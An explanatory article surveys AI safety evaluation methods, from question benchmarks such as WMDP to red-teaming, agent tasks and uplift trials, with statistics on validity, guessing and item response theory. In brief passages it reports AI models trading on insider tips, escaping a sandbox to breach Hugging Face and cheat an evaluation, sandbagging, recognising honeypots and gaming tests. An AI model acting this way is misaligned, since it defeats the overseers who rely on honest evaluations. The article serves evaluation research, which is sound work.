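# AI Safety Evaluation Methods from Cheap Benchmarks to Custom Multi-Step Tests, and How to Combine Them

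## What a safety evaluation has to decide, and the range of methods

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, that is relevant to serious harm. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece, or agents, which are language models with access to software tools. Developers test their own models before and after release, and government institutes and independent groups also test them. Some tests are question sets that a computer marks in minutes, while others take specialists or groups of volunteers weeks.

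The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as the first state-backed organisation of its kind, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It started with four methods: automated question sets, probing by experts, trials with human users, and tests of agents (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It described the question sets as "broad but shallow" and used them to decide where its experts should look more closely. This division of labour has lasted, but it works only as far as a cheap test can stand in for an expensive one, and nobody can judge that without knowing what each test is for.

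### The decision and the threat model

An evaluation starts from a decision about whether to release a model, whether to add safeguards first, or whether the evidence so far justifies a longer test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST in January 2026, puts defining objectives before running any test.

The decision determines how evaluators should set up the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, separates two cases in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. In a maximal-capability evaluation, testers work on the model before its guardrails are in place and use every tool that fits the threat, including further training, to find out which safeguards the model needs. In a safeguard evaluation, they test the finished system, mostly through prompts,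 to find out whether the safeguards hold. Testers measuring maximal capability therefore have to get around a refusal, while those testing safeguards record it as a result.

The decision also needs a threat model, which sets out the steps by which the AI system could cause or enable a given harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a model matters when it supplies something an actor still needs to make a harm feasible, beyond the money, skill, materials and access the actor already has. Help with uranium enrichment calculations is of little use to a person without centrifuges but may be very useful to a state that has them, so the same test score can mean different levels of risk for different actors. CSIS wants evaluators to specify the harmful outcome, the actor and that actor's existing means, the bottleneck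 that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also specify which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

These details shape the test. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) gives the example of an inexperienced attacker. The test prompts should then show the same inexperience, and evaluators might take them from recorded conversations with such users. The institute also aims to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a danger threshold. Otherwise, people can argue about what a score means after they have seen it.

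Evaluators can't test for a harm by causing it, so they measure a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want to know. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes how they get there. They begin with a concern, for instance that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They narrow it to an outcome, such as the model's ability to give technically sound protocols. Then they choose something they can measure, such as a score on biology questions or the time a person saves in planning. Each step adds assumptions. In this example, they are that a model that answers biology questions well can also give sound protocols, that sound protocols would help a non-expert, and that a lack of protocols was what held the non-expert back.

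Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain in statistical terms why a benchmark score may not predict performance on real tasks. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, we can predict a similar share on further questions from the same set. Real tasks come from outside the set, so whether the prediction applies to them depends on how well the questions represent those tasks. Adding more questions of the same sort cannot show how well they do.

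### Ability and tendency

Evaluations measure two properties, ability and tendency. Ability is what a system can do when somebody tries hard to make it succeed. Tendency, also called propensity, is what it does when it has several options. In an early demonstration for the AI Safety Institute, the testing group Apollo Research put a language model in charge of a simulated stock portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time. Placing a trade takes no special ability, so the test measured tendency.

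A model can have dangerous abilities without dangerous tendencies, or the reverse. CSIS points out that an obedient model may do great damage in the hands of a malicious user, while a disobedient one may be too weak to do any. A model with both dangerous abilities and dangerous tendencies is worse. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, showing ability, and used what they found to cheat on the evaluation, showing a dangerous tendency.

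Ability and tendency call for different test designs. Evaluators measuring ability coach the model, give it tools and let it try again, but those measuring tendency have to avoid steering it, because a model that follows a strong hint has shown little more than obedience. A tendency to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would also spoil a test of ability. Barnett and Thiergart discuss honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm without detection. Harmful behaviour in a honeypot reveals a problem, but good behaviour is weak evidence of good tendencies, because the model may have recognised the test.

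### The range of methods

The Frontier Model Forum sorts methods into benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on many models. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries, looking for harmful abilities or ways past the safeguards. In a controlled trial, some participants have access to the model and others do not. CSET instead distinguishes model safety evaluations, which examine a model's outputs ("is the model capable?"), from contextual safety evaluations, which examine what happens when people use it ("is the model useful?"). The Forum classes red-teaming as a test of the model, while CSET classes it as a test of the model in use. Both classifications are reasonable because a red-teamer's findings depend on the person's skill as well as on the system, and readers of red-team results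 should consider both.

For biology, the Frontier Model Forum sorts evaluations by its three methods and by four subjects: scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of laboratory or research processes. It further divides hazardous knowledge by the steps of the threat model, from ideation and design through acquisition and building to release and amplification. An evaluator can sort a set of tests into these categories to see which steps no test covers.

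The form of the answer matters a lot in automated evaluations. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, distinguishes multiple-choice evaluations, in which the model selects among given answers, from open-ended ones, in which many responses could be correct and graders use a rubric, a list of what a good answer contains. The AI Security Institute has language models grade open-ended answers using rubrics from domain experts, and calibrates the models against human experts' scores. It finds open-ended questions much more informative, though multiple-choice ones are easy to mark. For agents, it often uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system and a program can check whether it did. An agent also needs a scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and lets it act repeatedly and respond to errors.

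The table shows the range of methods. Its prices come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which counts computing, model fees and grading for one pass through a benchmark, but not the labour of writing the tasks. The durations for whole exercises come from the AI Security Institute. "Loss" in the top row is a model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training.

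| Method | What evaluators score | Main source of cost | Time and price | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | Prediction of unseen text | Running the model once over the text | Computing time only; no price in the 2026 survey | The model predicts this kind of text better than another model does |
| Multiple-choice questions | Share of correct choices | Writing and checking questions | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting; $85 to $10,926 in fees per model for HELM, a 2022 suite of 42 mostly question-and-text scenarios | The model can recognise correct answers in this field |
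| Open answers with a grader | Rubric points that each answer meets | Writing rubrics, grading, calibrating the grader | As above; no separate price | The model can produce advice that meets experts' criteria |
| Automated multi-step tasks | The end state, such as a captured flag or working code | Building environments; long and repeated runs | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with custom elicitation; $0.12 to $2,829 per pass on agent benchmarks | This model in this scaffold completed these tasks by itself |
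| Custom long tasks | The product of hours of work, against a rubric or human results | Building tasks, human comparison, hardware, grading | 8 to 24 hours per attempt on comparable research benchmarks; about $140 to $9,500 per pass; no price for building | The model can carry out a particular stage of the threat model in a realistic setting |
| Expert red-teaming | What experts obtain from the model | Expert time | 1–2 weeks for a limited exercise, several weeks for a full one; no price | A given kind of harmful help, or a way past the safeguards, exists |
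| Uplift trials | Difference between people with and without the model | Participants, supervision, design and analysis | Several weeks; no price | Access to the model changed this group's performance on this task by a measured amount |

The price ranges are wide because an agent benchmark measures a model, a scaffold and a budget together, and any of them can change the cost tenfold. Grading can cost more than running the agents. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and graders check the work against 8,316 criteria. One set of attempts with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $8,000. Grading with a small model added $66 per paper. Grading with o1 would have cost about $830 per paper, or about $16,600 in total, twice as much as the attempts.

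Repeating an evaluation multiplies its cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once each on nine agent benchmarks, and eight runs of everything would have cost about $320,000. Evaluators have published durations but few prices for the methods that depend on people, so it is hard to compare the cost of an uplift trial with that of a long automated task.

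### Cost and validity

A lower row in the table does not necessarily give better evidence than the one above it. The lower rows tend to come closer to the harm, but that closeness depends on good design, and spending more money does not guarantee it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property that people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into parts that an evaluator can check one by one: whether the items cover all important aspects of the property, whether they resemble the real setting, whether the score predicts later performance, and whether it agrees with tests of similar properties and only with those. The paper's 29 reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks. They found that 53.4% of the benchmark articles offered evidence of construct validity and that fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used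 complete real-world tasks.

Reliability is the separate question of whether repeating the test would give the same score. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the same review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A NIST report on 22 models and three popular benchmarks shows how a regression can estimate accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test, with an error range and a difficulty estimate for each question. These estimates show how precise a score is, but not whether the test used the right questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score while covering too little of the property it is meant to measure.

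BBQ, a widely used benchmark for social bias, shows how this happens. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher. A developer who reports a rising BBQ score as progress on bias may actually be seeing better reasoning.

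The same study found that safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", often ranked models differently. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, since a word like "bias" may cover several distinct things. Either way, a benchmark's label is a poor guide to what it tests. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) argues that validity depends on the claim people draw from a score, and that they should state that claim first. For example, a score on virology questions may be good evidence of knowledge of virology but poor evidence about the chance of an outbreak.

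Expensive tests have the same problem. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline customer-service tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a multi-step benchmark on which a single pass can cost up to $180. Presumably many of those tasks counted inaction as the right outcome. Spending more also doesn't guarantee a higher score. On a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold reached 40% for $1,577, and another reached 42% for $171. Researchers found they could cut HELM's computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep almost the same ranking of models.

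In trials with people, differences between participants add another source of noise. CSET cites a study of biological attack planning in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. With few participants, the two effects are easy to confuse. Cheap tests can also mislead, even when they look practical. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that the published biology benchmarks, including some that test practical laboratory skills, have all saturated rapidly, meaning that top models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. The implications for real risk are uncertain because the benchmarks leave out so much of laboratory work. Cost and validity are best assessed separately, and an evaluator has to justify both assessments.

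### What success and failure prove

When a model genuinely completes a task, its success sets a lower bound on its ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded under other conditions.

Barnett and Thiergart give an example of how much a better scaffold can raise a model's score. CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of attack skills, contains programs with buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original test. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% measurement was accurate, but a decision-maker who read it as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated its ability.

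Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. The AI Security Institute's methods include rewriting prompts, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on the kind of task being tested, breaking its safeguards, and building a scaffold. In 2024 the institute said it was still a long way from claiming that it could draw out as much ability as a well-motivated actor could. If evaluators tune prompts on the same tasks they later score, the results will overstate what the model can do on other tasks, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

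Concluding that a model cannot enable a harm because it failed a test assumes that the harm requires the tested skill and that the model lacks it. But poor elicitation can make a model fail a test of a skill it has, and the harm may not require that skill. For example, a model that cannot discover new software flaws may still help a criminal who relies on old flaws that companies have not fixed. The AI Security Institute has found that performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area does not show that a model is safe in the others.

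Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing under current methods can put an upper bound on a model's abilities, because another prompt, tool or round of training might always succeed. This is logically right, but they acknowledge that decisions about misuse don't require such a bound. Evaluators only have to be better than the likely attackers at bringing out the model's abilities, and they may have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. That standard is reachable against amateurs but doubtful against a state with its own specialists, and a leak of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would remove much of the evaluators' advantage. For a system that acts on its own, the comparison with human attackers no longer helps, since the system might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

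Readers can therefore interpret a negative result only if they know how much effort went into the test. If they know that four specialists with certain tools and two weeks could not get the model to do something, they can compare that effort with what a particular attacker could manage. The result does not justify the broader claim that the model cannot do it.

### One cyberattack through three methods

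An intruder attacking a company's network typically finds a weakness, gets in, moves from machine to machine and copies data out. Evaluators cannot test every step with equal care, so they have to choose which ones to focus on. To help with that choice, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) assembles a collection of typical attack chains, drawing on more than 12,000 real instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks and on incident records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security firm Mandiant. It then looks for bottlenecks, stages that are hard for the attacker and give the defender a good chance to intervene, and uses experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase in past attacks.

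Suppose the hardest step for a criminal of modest skill is breaking into a computer system. An evaluator can use a question set to check whether the model knows how common weaknesses arise and how attackers exploit them. If the model scores high, a lack of such knowledge need no longer stop the criminal. But textbooks and search engines supply many of the same facts, so a high score by itself is a weak reason to withhold the model, though it is a good reason to test further.

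A capture-the-flag task tests what a model can do rather than what it knows. The agent receives a set of tools and a target machine, and has to find and exploit the weakness without help. Success shows that the model can get through the bottleneck by itself, at least on a target like this one. The record of the attempt can be as useful as the score. In a 2023 demonstration, METR, a research group that tests AI agents, told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered. In one run, the agent researched the student accurately and drafted the email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. A pass-or-fail test would have counted this only as a failure, but evaluators could see from the record which parts of the chain the agent could already do and which still needed a person.

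An uplift trial studies the criminal and the model together. Participants of modest skill attempt the same break-in on a test system, some with the model and some with ordinary search tools, and the difference between the groups estimates what the model adds. The comparison group is essential. In an early study by the AI Safety Institute and the security company Trail of Bits, experts divided an attack into tasks and compared a model's performance on each with that of experts. They concluded that the model might help novices with a limited number of the tasks, but they had to rely on their own judgement because nobody had measured how novices did without it.

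The result that should count most depends on who acts in the threat model. For a criminal who asks a chatbot for advice, the trial with people comes closest to the harm. For agents that carry out an intrusion with no person directing the attack, as the models did at Hugging Face, a long multi-step task is a better test than a trial with volunteers, which would measure the wrong thing.

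## Running question benchmarks, and what their scores show

Question sets test the knowledge part of a threat model, and once they exist, evaluators can run them on every new model at little cost. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a useful example because its makers documented how they built it and other researchers have since found faults in it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented it as 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Later users work with fewer questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge), lists about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

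### Writing and vetting the questions

WMDP starts from a threat model for each field. For cybersecurity, it divides an attack into reconnaissance, weaponisation, exploitation and what follows a break-in. It puts particular weight on weaponisation, because finding a flaw and writing the code to exploit it is often the hardest stage.

A public set of questions about dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the questions instead cover precursors to that knowledge, topics close to it, and single components of a weapon that are of little use alone. At least two experts from different organisations reviewed every question. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers checked the set against US export rules. The effort cost over $200,000, or roughly $48 a question.

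WMDP thus uses knowledge as a proxy for the ability to do harm, and harmless knowledge as a proxy for harmful knowledge. Li and colleagues tested the second proxy with 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They gave these questions to two models before and after unlearning, and each version scored about the same on them as on the public ones. That is encouraging, though 122 questions can only show rough agreement.

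They also say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan.

### Multiple choice or open answers

Multiple choice is easy to mark, but it only tests whether the model can recognise a right answer, while a person seeking help needs the model to produce one.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. The study gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, hard mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check exactly. It also marked the model on the same problems in several other ways and compared each result with the exact check. It measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

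| Method | How it works | Agreement with the exact check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The model sees only the question; software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | The model sees the question and all options, and picks one | 0.26 |
| Option-by-option | The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Judge without a reference | A second, large model decides whether the free answer is right | 0.72 |
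| Answer matching | A second model compares the free answer with a reference answer | 0.97 to 0.98 |

In multiple choice, 85% of the errors were false positives, in which the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer. Answer matching did well even with a very small second model, because comparing two answers is easier than working out which is right. On two sets of natural-language questions, Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 answers each, and recent matching models agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching to answer matching also changed the models' ranking and lowered scores by more than 20 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

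Open-answer questions need not cost more to run than multiple-choice ones. Models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions, often solving the problem first and then going through the options, and with most matchers this extra text cost more than the matching step. The bigger drawback is losing questions, because many multiple-choice items make no sense without their options or have several correct answers. Removing these cut the two sets by more than half. The study also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or with several answers at once. It recommends reporting a multiple-choice score as well, so that a model that does well only with the matcher attracts suspicion.

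### Prompting and scoring

Li and colleagues tested models on WMDP with a zero-shot prompt, which contains the question and its options but no worked examples. They used a public software package that keeps the prompt's wording constant, because small changes to a prompt can affect a model's score.

Some evaluators score multiple-choice questions using the model's probabilities. At the point where the model should answer, software reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. This always yields an answer, even from a model that would have refused in conversation. But it requires access to the probabilities, and the model can't reason before it answers.

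The alternative is to let the model write and then extract its choice from the text. This suits current models, which do much of their reasoning in writing before they answer. The evaluator has to decide beforehand how to count refusals and unreadable answers. If the aim is to measure maximal capability, counting a refusal as a wrong answer is a mistake, because a model may refuse a question it could answer. The format can affect measurements of behaviour as well as knowledge.

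Cloze scoring also uses probabilities but hides the options from the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers measured the probability the model gave each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and treated the most likely one as its choice. They had to drop 197 questions that depend on seeing the options, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076. Their models had no chat training, so open answers were hardly practical. The agreement of 0.07 in the table is a strong argument against using cloze scoring for a model that can write out its reasoning.

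### Guessing, sampling error and the report

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its expected score p is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives

k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75.

An observed score of 62.5% therefore corresponds to 50% of answers known. Zephyr-7B, a small open model in the WMDP paper, scored 65.5% in biology and 42.9% in cybersecurity. The correction gives 54% and 24%, so the known share is more than twice as large in biology, although the raw scores are much closer. For questions with ten options, the formula uses 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.25 and 0.75.

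The correction assumes that the model either identifies the right answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but has to guess between the other two, will score 50% on average. Its corrected score will be 33%, the same as if it had identified a third of the answers and guessed the rest at random.

The next number to work out is the sampling error. If the questions are a random sample of those that the evaluator might have asked, the standard error of a score is

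√(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of questions. For 500 questions at 70% this is about 2 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about plus or minus 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Correcting for guessing stretches it, because the formula divides by 0.75: the corrected score here is 60%, plus or minus 5.4. On the 122 withheld WMDP questions, a model scoring around 65% has a margin of more than 8 points.

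Comparisons between models are even less certain. If one model scores 70% and another 74%, each on its own 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.6 points, so the lead may be due to chance. When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually gives a narrower margin. Models tend to get questions drawn from the same source right or wrong together, and the simple formula then understates the error. WMDP includes biology questions based on research papers, so the formula could well understate the error there.

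Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on the share of passes and failures, typically without a confidence interval. They object to calling this share a probability of unsafe behaviour, because it is a frequency on chosen prompts, which real users may send often or almost never. They combined failure rates with estimates of how common the prompts are in actual use and showed that two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in risk once deployed. Only 34% of the benchmarks specified which risks they left out.

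A usable report on a question set therefore gives the set's version and number of questions, the prompt, the scoring method, how refusals were handled, the score with its margin of error, and the risks the questions don't cover. The faults below can shift a score by far more than the margin of error.

### Answers from the options alone

Always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues found this and several other shortcuts in an audit. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the rate of blind guessing. The best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, probably hadn't memorized the answers, since its training data reportedly ended in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

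All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the set. If they had guessed at random, they would have all been right on about 20. Three models that each had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly would have all been right on only about 160, so these models were evidently picking up the same clues. The audit removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

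Shortcuts had a large effect on scores. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 52.8% on the full set, 73.3% on the shortcut questions and 43.2% on the robust ones. After correction for guessing, the estimated share of questions it answered correctly was 37% on the full set and 24% on the robust questions.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach models false information by training them on biology documents that another model had deliberately filled with errors. But the models' scores on hazardous biology often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to exploit clues in the questions. If so, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained knowledge.

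Filtering removes only the shortcuts that the filtering models find. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, many of them written by a language model. It scored 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA v2, which tests common misconceptions and had been revised to remove a known shortcut. GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of an older benchmark, was easier to answer this way than the original, with a score of 93% compared with 87%. The cleaning had worked against models that researchers only prompted, but it didn't stop a model trained to find shortcuts.

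The robust WMDP subset was also filtered using prompted models, so it may still contain shortcuts those models didn't find. The filter may also have removed some good questions, because a model that knows virology can sometimes guess the question from the four options, and the filter counts that as a shortcut. A model that could use a shortcut also doesn't necessarily do so when it sees the whole question. An evaluator can at least run the options-only test on any new set, which costs almost nothing, and report the result as the true floor instead of 25%. Open answers remove the problem for questions that still work without options.

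### Training on the test questions

If a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data, the model can recall answers that it could not have worked out. This can happen by accident, because training data include much of the public internet. The usual sign is that the model scores higher on public questions than on comparable private ones, or higher on questions written before its training data cutoff than on later ones.

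WMDP's withheld questions could be used to check whether a model has seen the public ones. The comparison in the original paper did not do this, because both models were older than the benchmark. A newer model could have seen the public questions, but with only 122 private ones, its scores on the two sets would have to differ by about 9 points before an evaluator could tell the gap from chance. The private questions also cover more sensitive material, so a gap might reflect their content. A better design would set aside a large random sample of the questions from the start.

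Familiarity with the question format can also raise a score, even when no test questions have leaked. O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their models on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained hazardous biology. Scores on the robust WMDP questions rose by about 2 points. This increase is small compared with the effect of the shortcuts, but the models had already seen a lot of exam-style text.

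Private questions are the standard remedy, but outsiders cannot inspect them for errors or shortcuts, and running them on a developer's servers reveals them to the developer.

### Saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most of them tests of general ability. A benchmark saturates as it loses the power to separate the best models. The paper's saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

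That count depends on a choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the study used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. For a benchmark of 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the index is 0.96 (very high saturation) with the square root and 0.44 (moderate) with the full number. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, the order of the benchmarks changed little but only 18% stayed in the same category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

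Age and size were the factors most consistently linked to saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference is not statistically significant. Large benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

The findings on remedies for saturation are mostly negative. Benchmarks with private questions were as saturated as public ones, although only four of the 60 were private. The 31 benchmarks with open answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed answers. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others at a similar age, but the groups differed so much in age that this is weak support for expert curation. Although neither keeps a test hard, private questions still help expose memorisation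 and open answers still help remove shortcuts.

A test of dangerous knowledge still provides some information when it is saturated, meaning that every leading model scores near the top. Evaluators can no longer use it to argue that a model lacks the knowledge, so they need harder questions or a different kind of test. Newer sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test with its questions on images, have tried harder questions.

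### Scores that track general ability

Some benchmarks labeled as safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, so developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, a paper named after this risk, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They gave each model a single capability score using the first principal component, the weighted combination of the tests along which the models differ most, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the rankings.

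| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising strong models | 78% |
| BBQ, answer stated in the text | Social bias | 77% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| BBQ, answer not stated | Social bias | −37% |
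| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour in every row, so the last row shows that more capable models were more sycophantic. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore added little information beyond what a general exam would provide. The two halves of BBQ, the bias benchmark in which accuracy rose with reasoning, gave opposite results, so a single BBQ score mixes two quantities.

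The scoring rule alone can change how strongly a benchmark's scores correlate with accuracy. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two common ways. One measure had a 20% correlation with accuracy, and the other had a 95.5% correlation.

These correlations come from models ranging from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion. Across that range, scores on almost any knowledge test will rise with general ability, but the correlation may be much weaker among the few strongest models. A high correlation is expected in a test like WMDP, and is not a defect, because hazardous knowledge is a kind of ability. The correlation becomes a problem when a developer reports such a score as evidence of better behaviour, or pays for a new test that repeats an old one. Ren and colleagues recommend that makers of safety benchmarks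 publish each benchmark's correlation with general ability, because they found it hard to predict from the benchmark's description.

Later data from a larger group of models suggest that safety benchmarks don't measure one common property either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, and three explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, ranked models in nearly the same way. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more requests of every kind scores higher on the first two and lower on the third. Averaging all eight scores hides this trade-off and counts refusal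 several times.

### Fewer questions through item response theory

Many questions in a large set are wasted on any given model because they are far too easy or far too hard for it. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, finds the informative ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a version in which each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance that the model gives the rewarded answer is

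P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty (b), the model has a 50% chance of passing. The question's discrimination (a) sets how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. The information a question provides about a model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing, and it peaks when P is 50%. If a = 2 and b = 0, the information is 1 for a model with ability 0. For a model with ability 2, which passes 98% of the time, it is 0.07, about a fourteenth as much.

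Adaptive testing uses this to choose questions one at a time:

1. Run the full benchmark on many models and estimate a and b for every question.
2. Give a new model a starting estimate of ability, normally the average.
3. Ask the question that is most informative at that estimate.
4. Update the estimate from the answer, then choose the next question.
5. Stop after a set number of questions and convert the result into a predicted score on the full benchmark, with a formula fitted to the earlier models.

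The researchers estimated the question parameters on three quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. With about ten adaptive questions, the method estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions, while using 97% to 99% fewer questions than the full benchmarks. The predicted rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks.

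The advantage shrinks quickly as the test grows. With 25 questions, the error was only 4% to 21% lower than with randomly selected ones, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 questions may therefore do as well with a random sample and no statistical model. The first step also takes a lot of resources, so it is worthwhile only for someone who tests many models or many versions of one model during training.

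Having few models also makes discrimination hard to estimate. Human exams have thousands of test-takers, but with fewer than 200, a question can look highly discriminating by luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting the models in half. Without a correction, the 25 questions from AdvBench, another refusal benchmark, that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that adaptive testing works on safety benchmarks. It notes that discrimination varies widely between benchmarks and that many models score near the ceiling.

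The same statistics can reveal some cheating. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prompted models to behave extra cautiously during a test. When the models did so only on some questions, the method flagged at least 80% of runs, while wrongly flagging 10% of honest models. When they did so on every question, it flagged 35%, because they resembled ordinary, more cautious models. Comparing the results with earlier estimates of the same model's ability raised detection to at least 94%. The researchers did not test a model trained to evade these checks.

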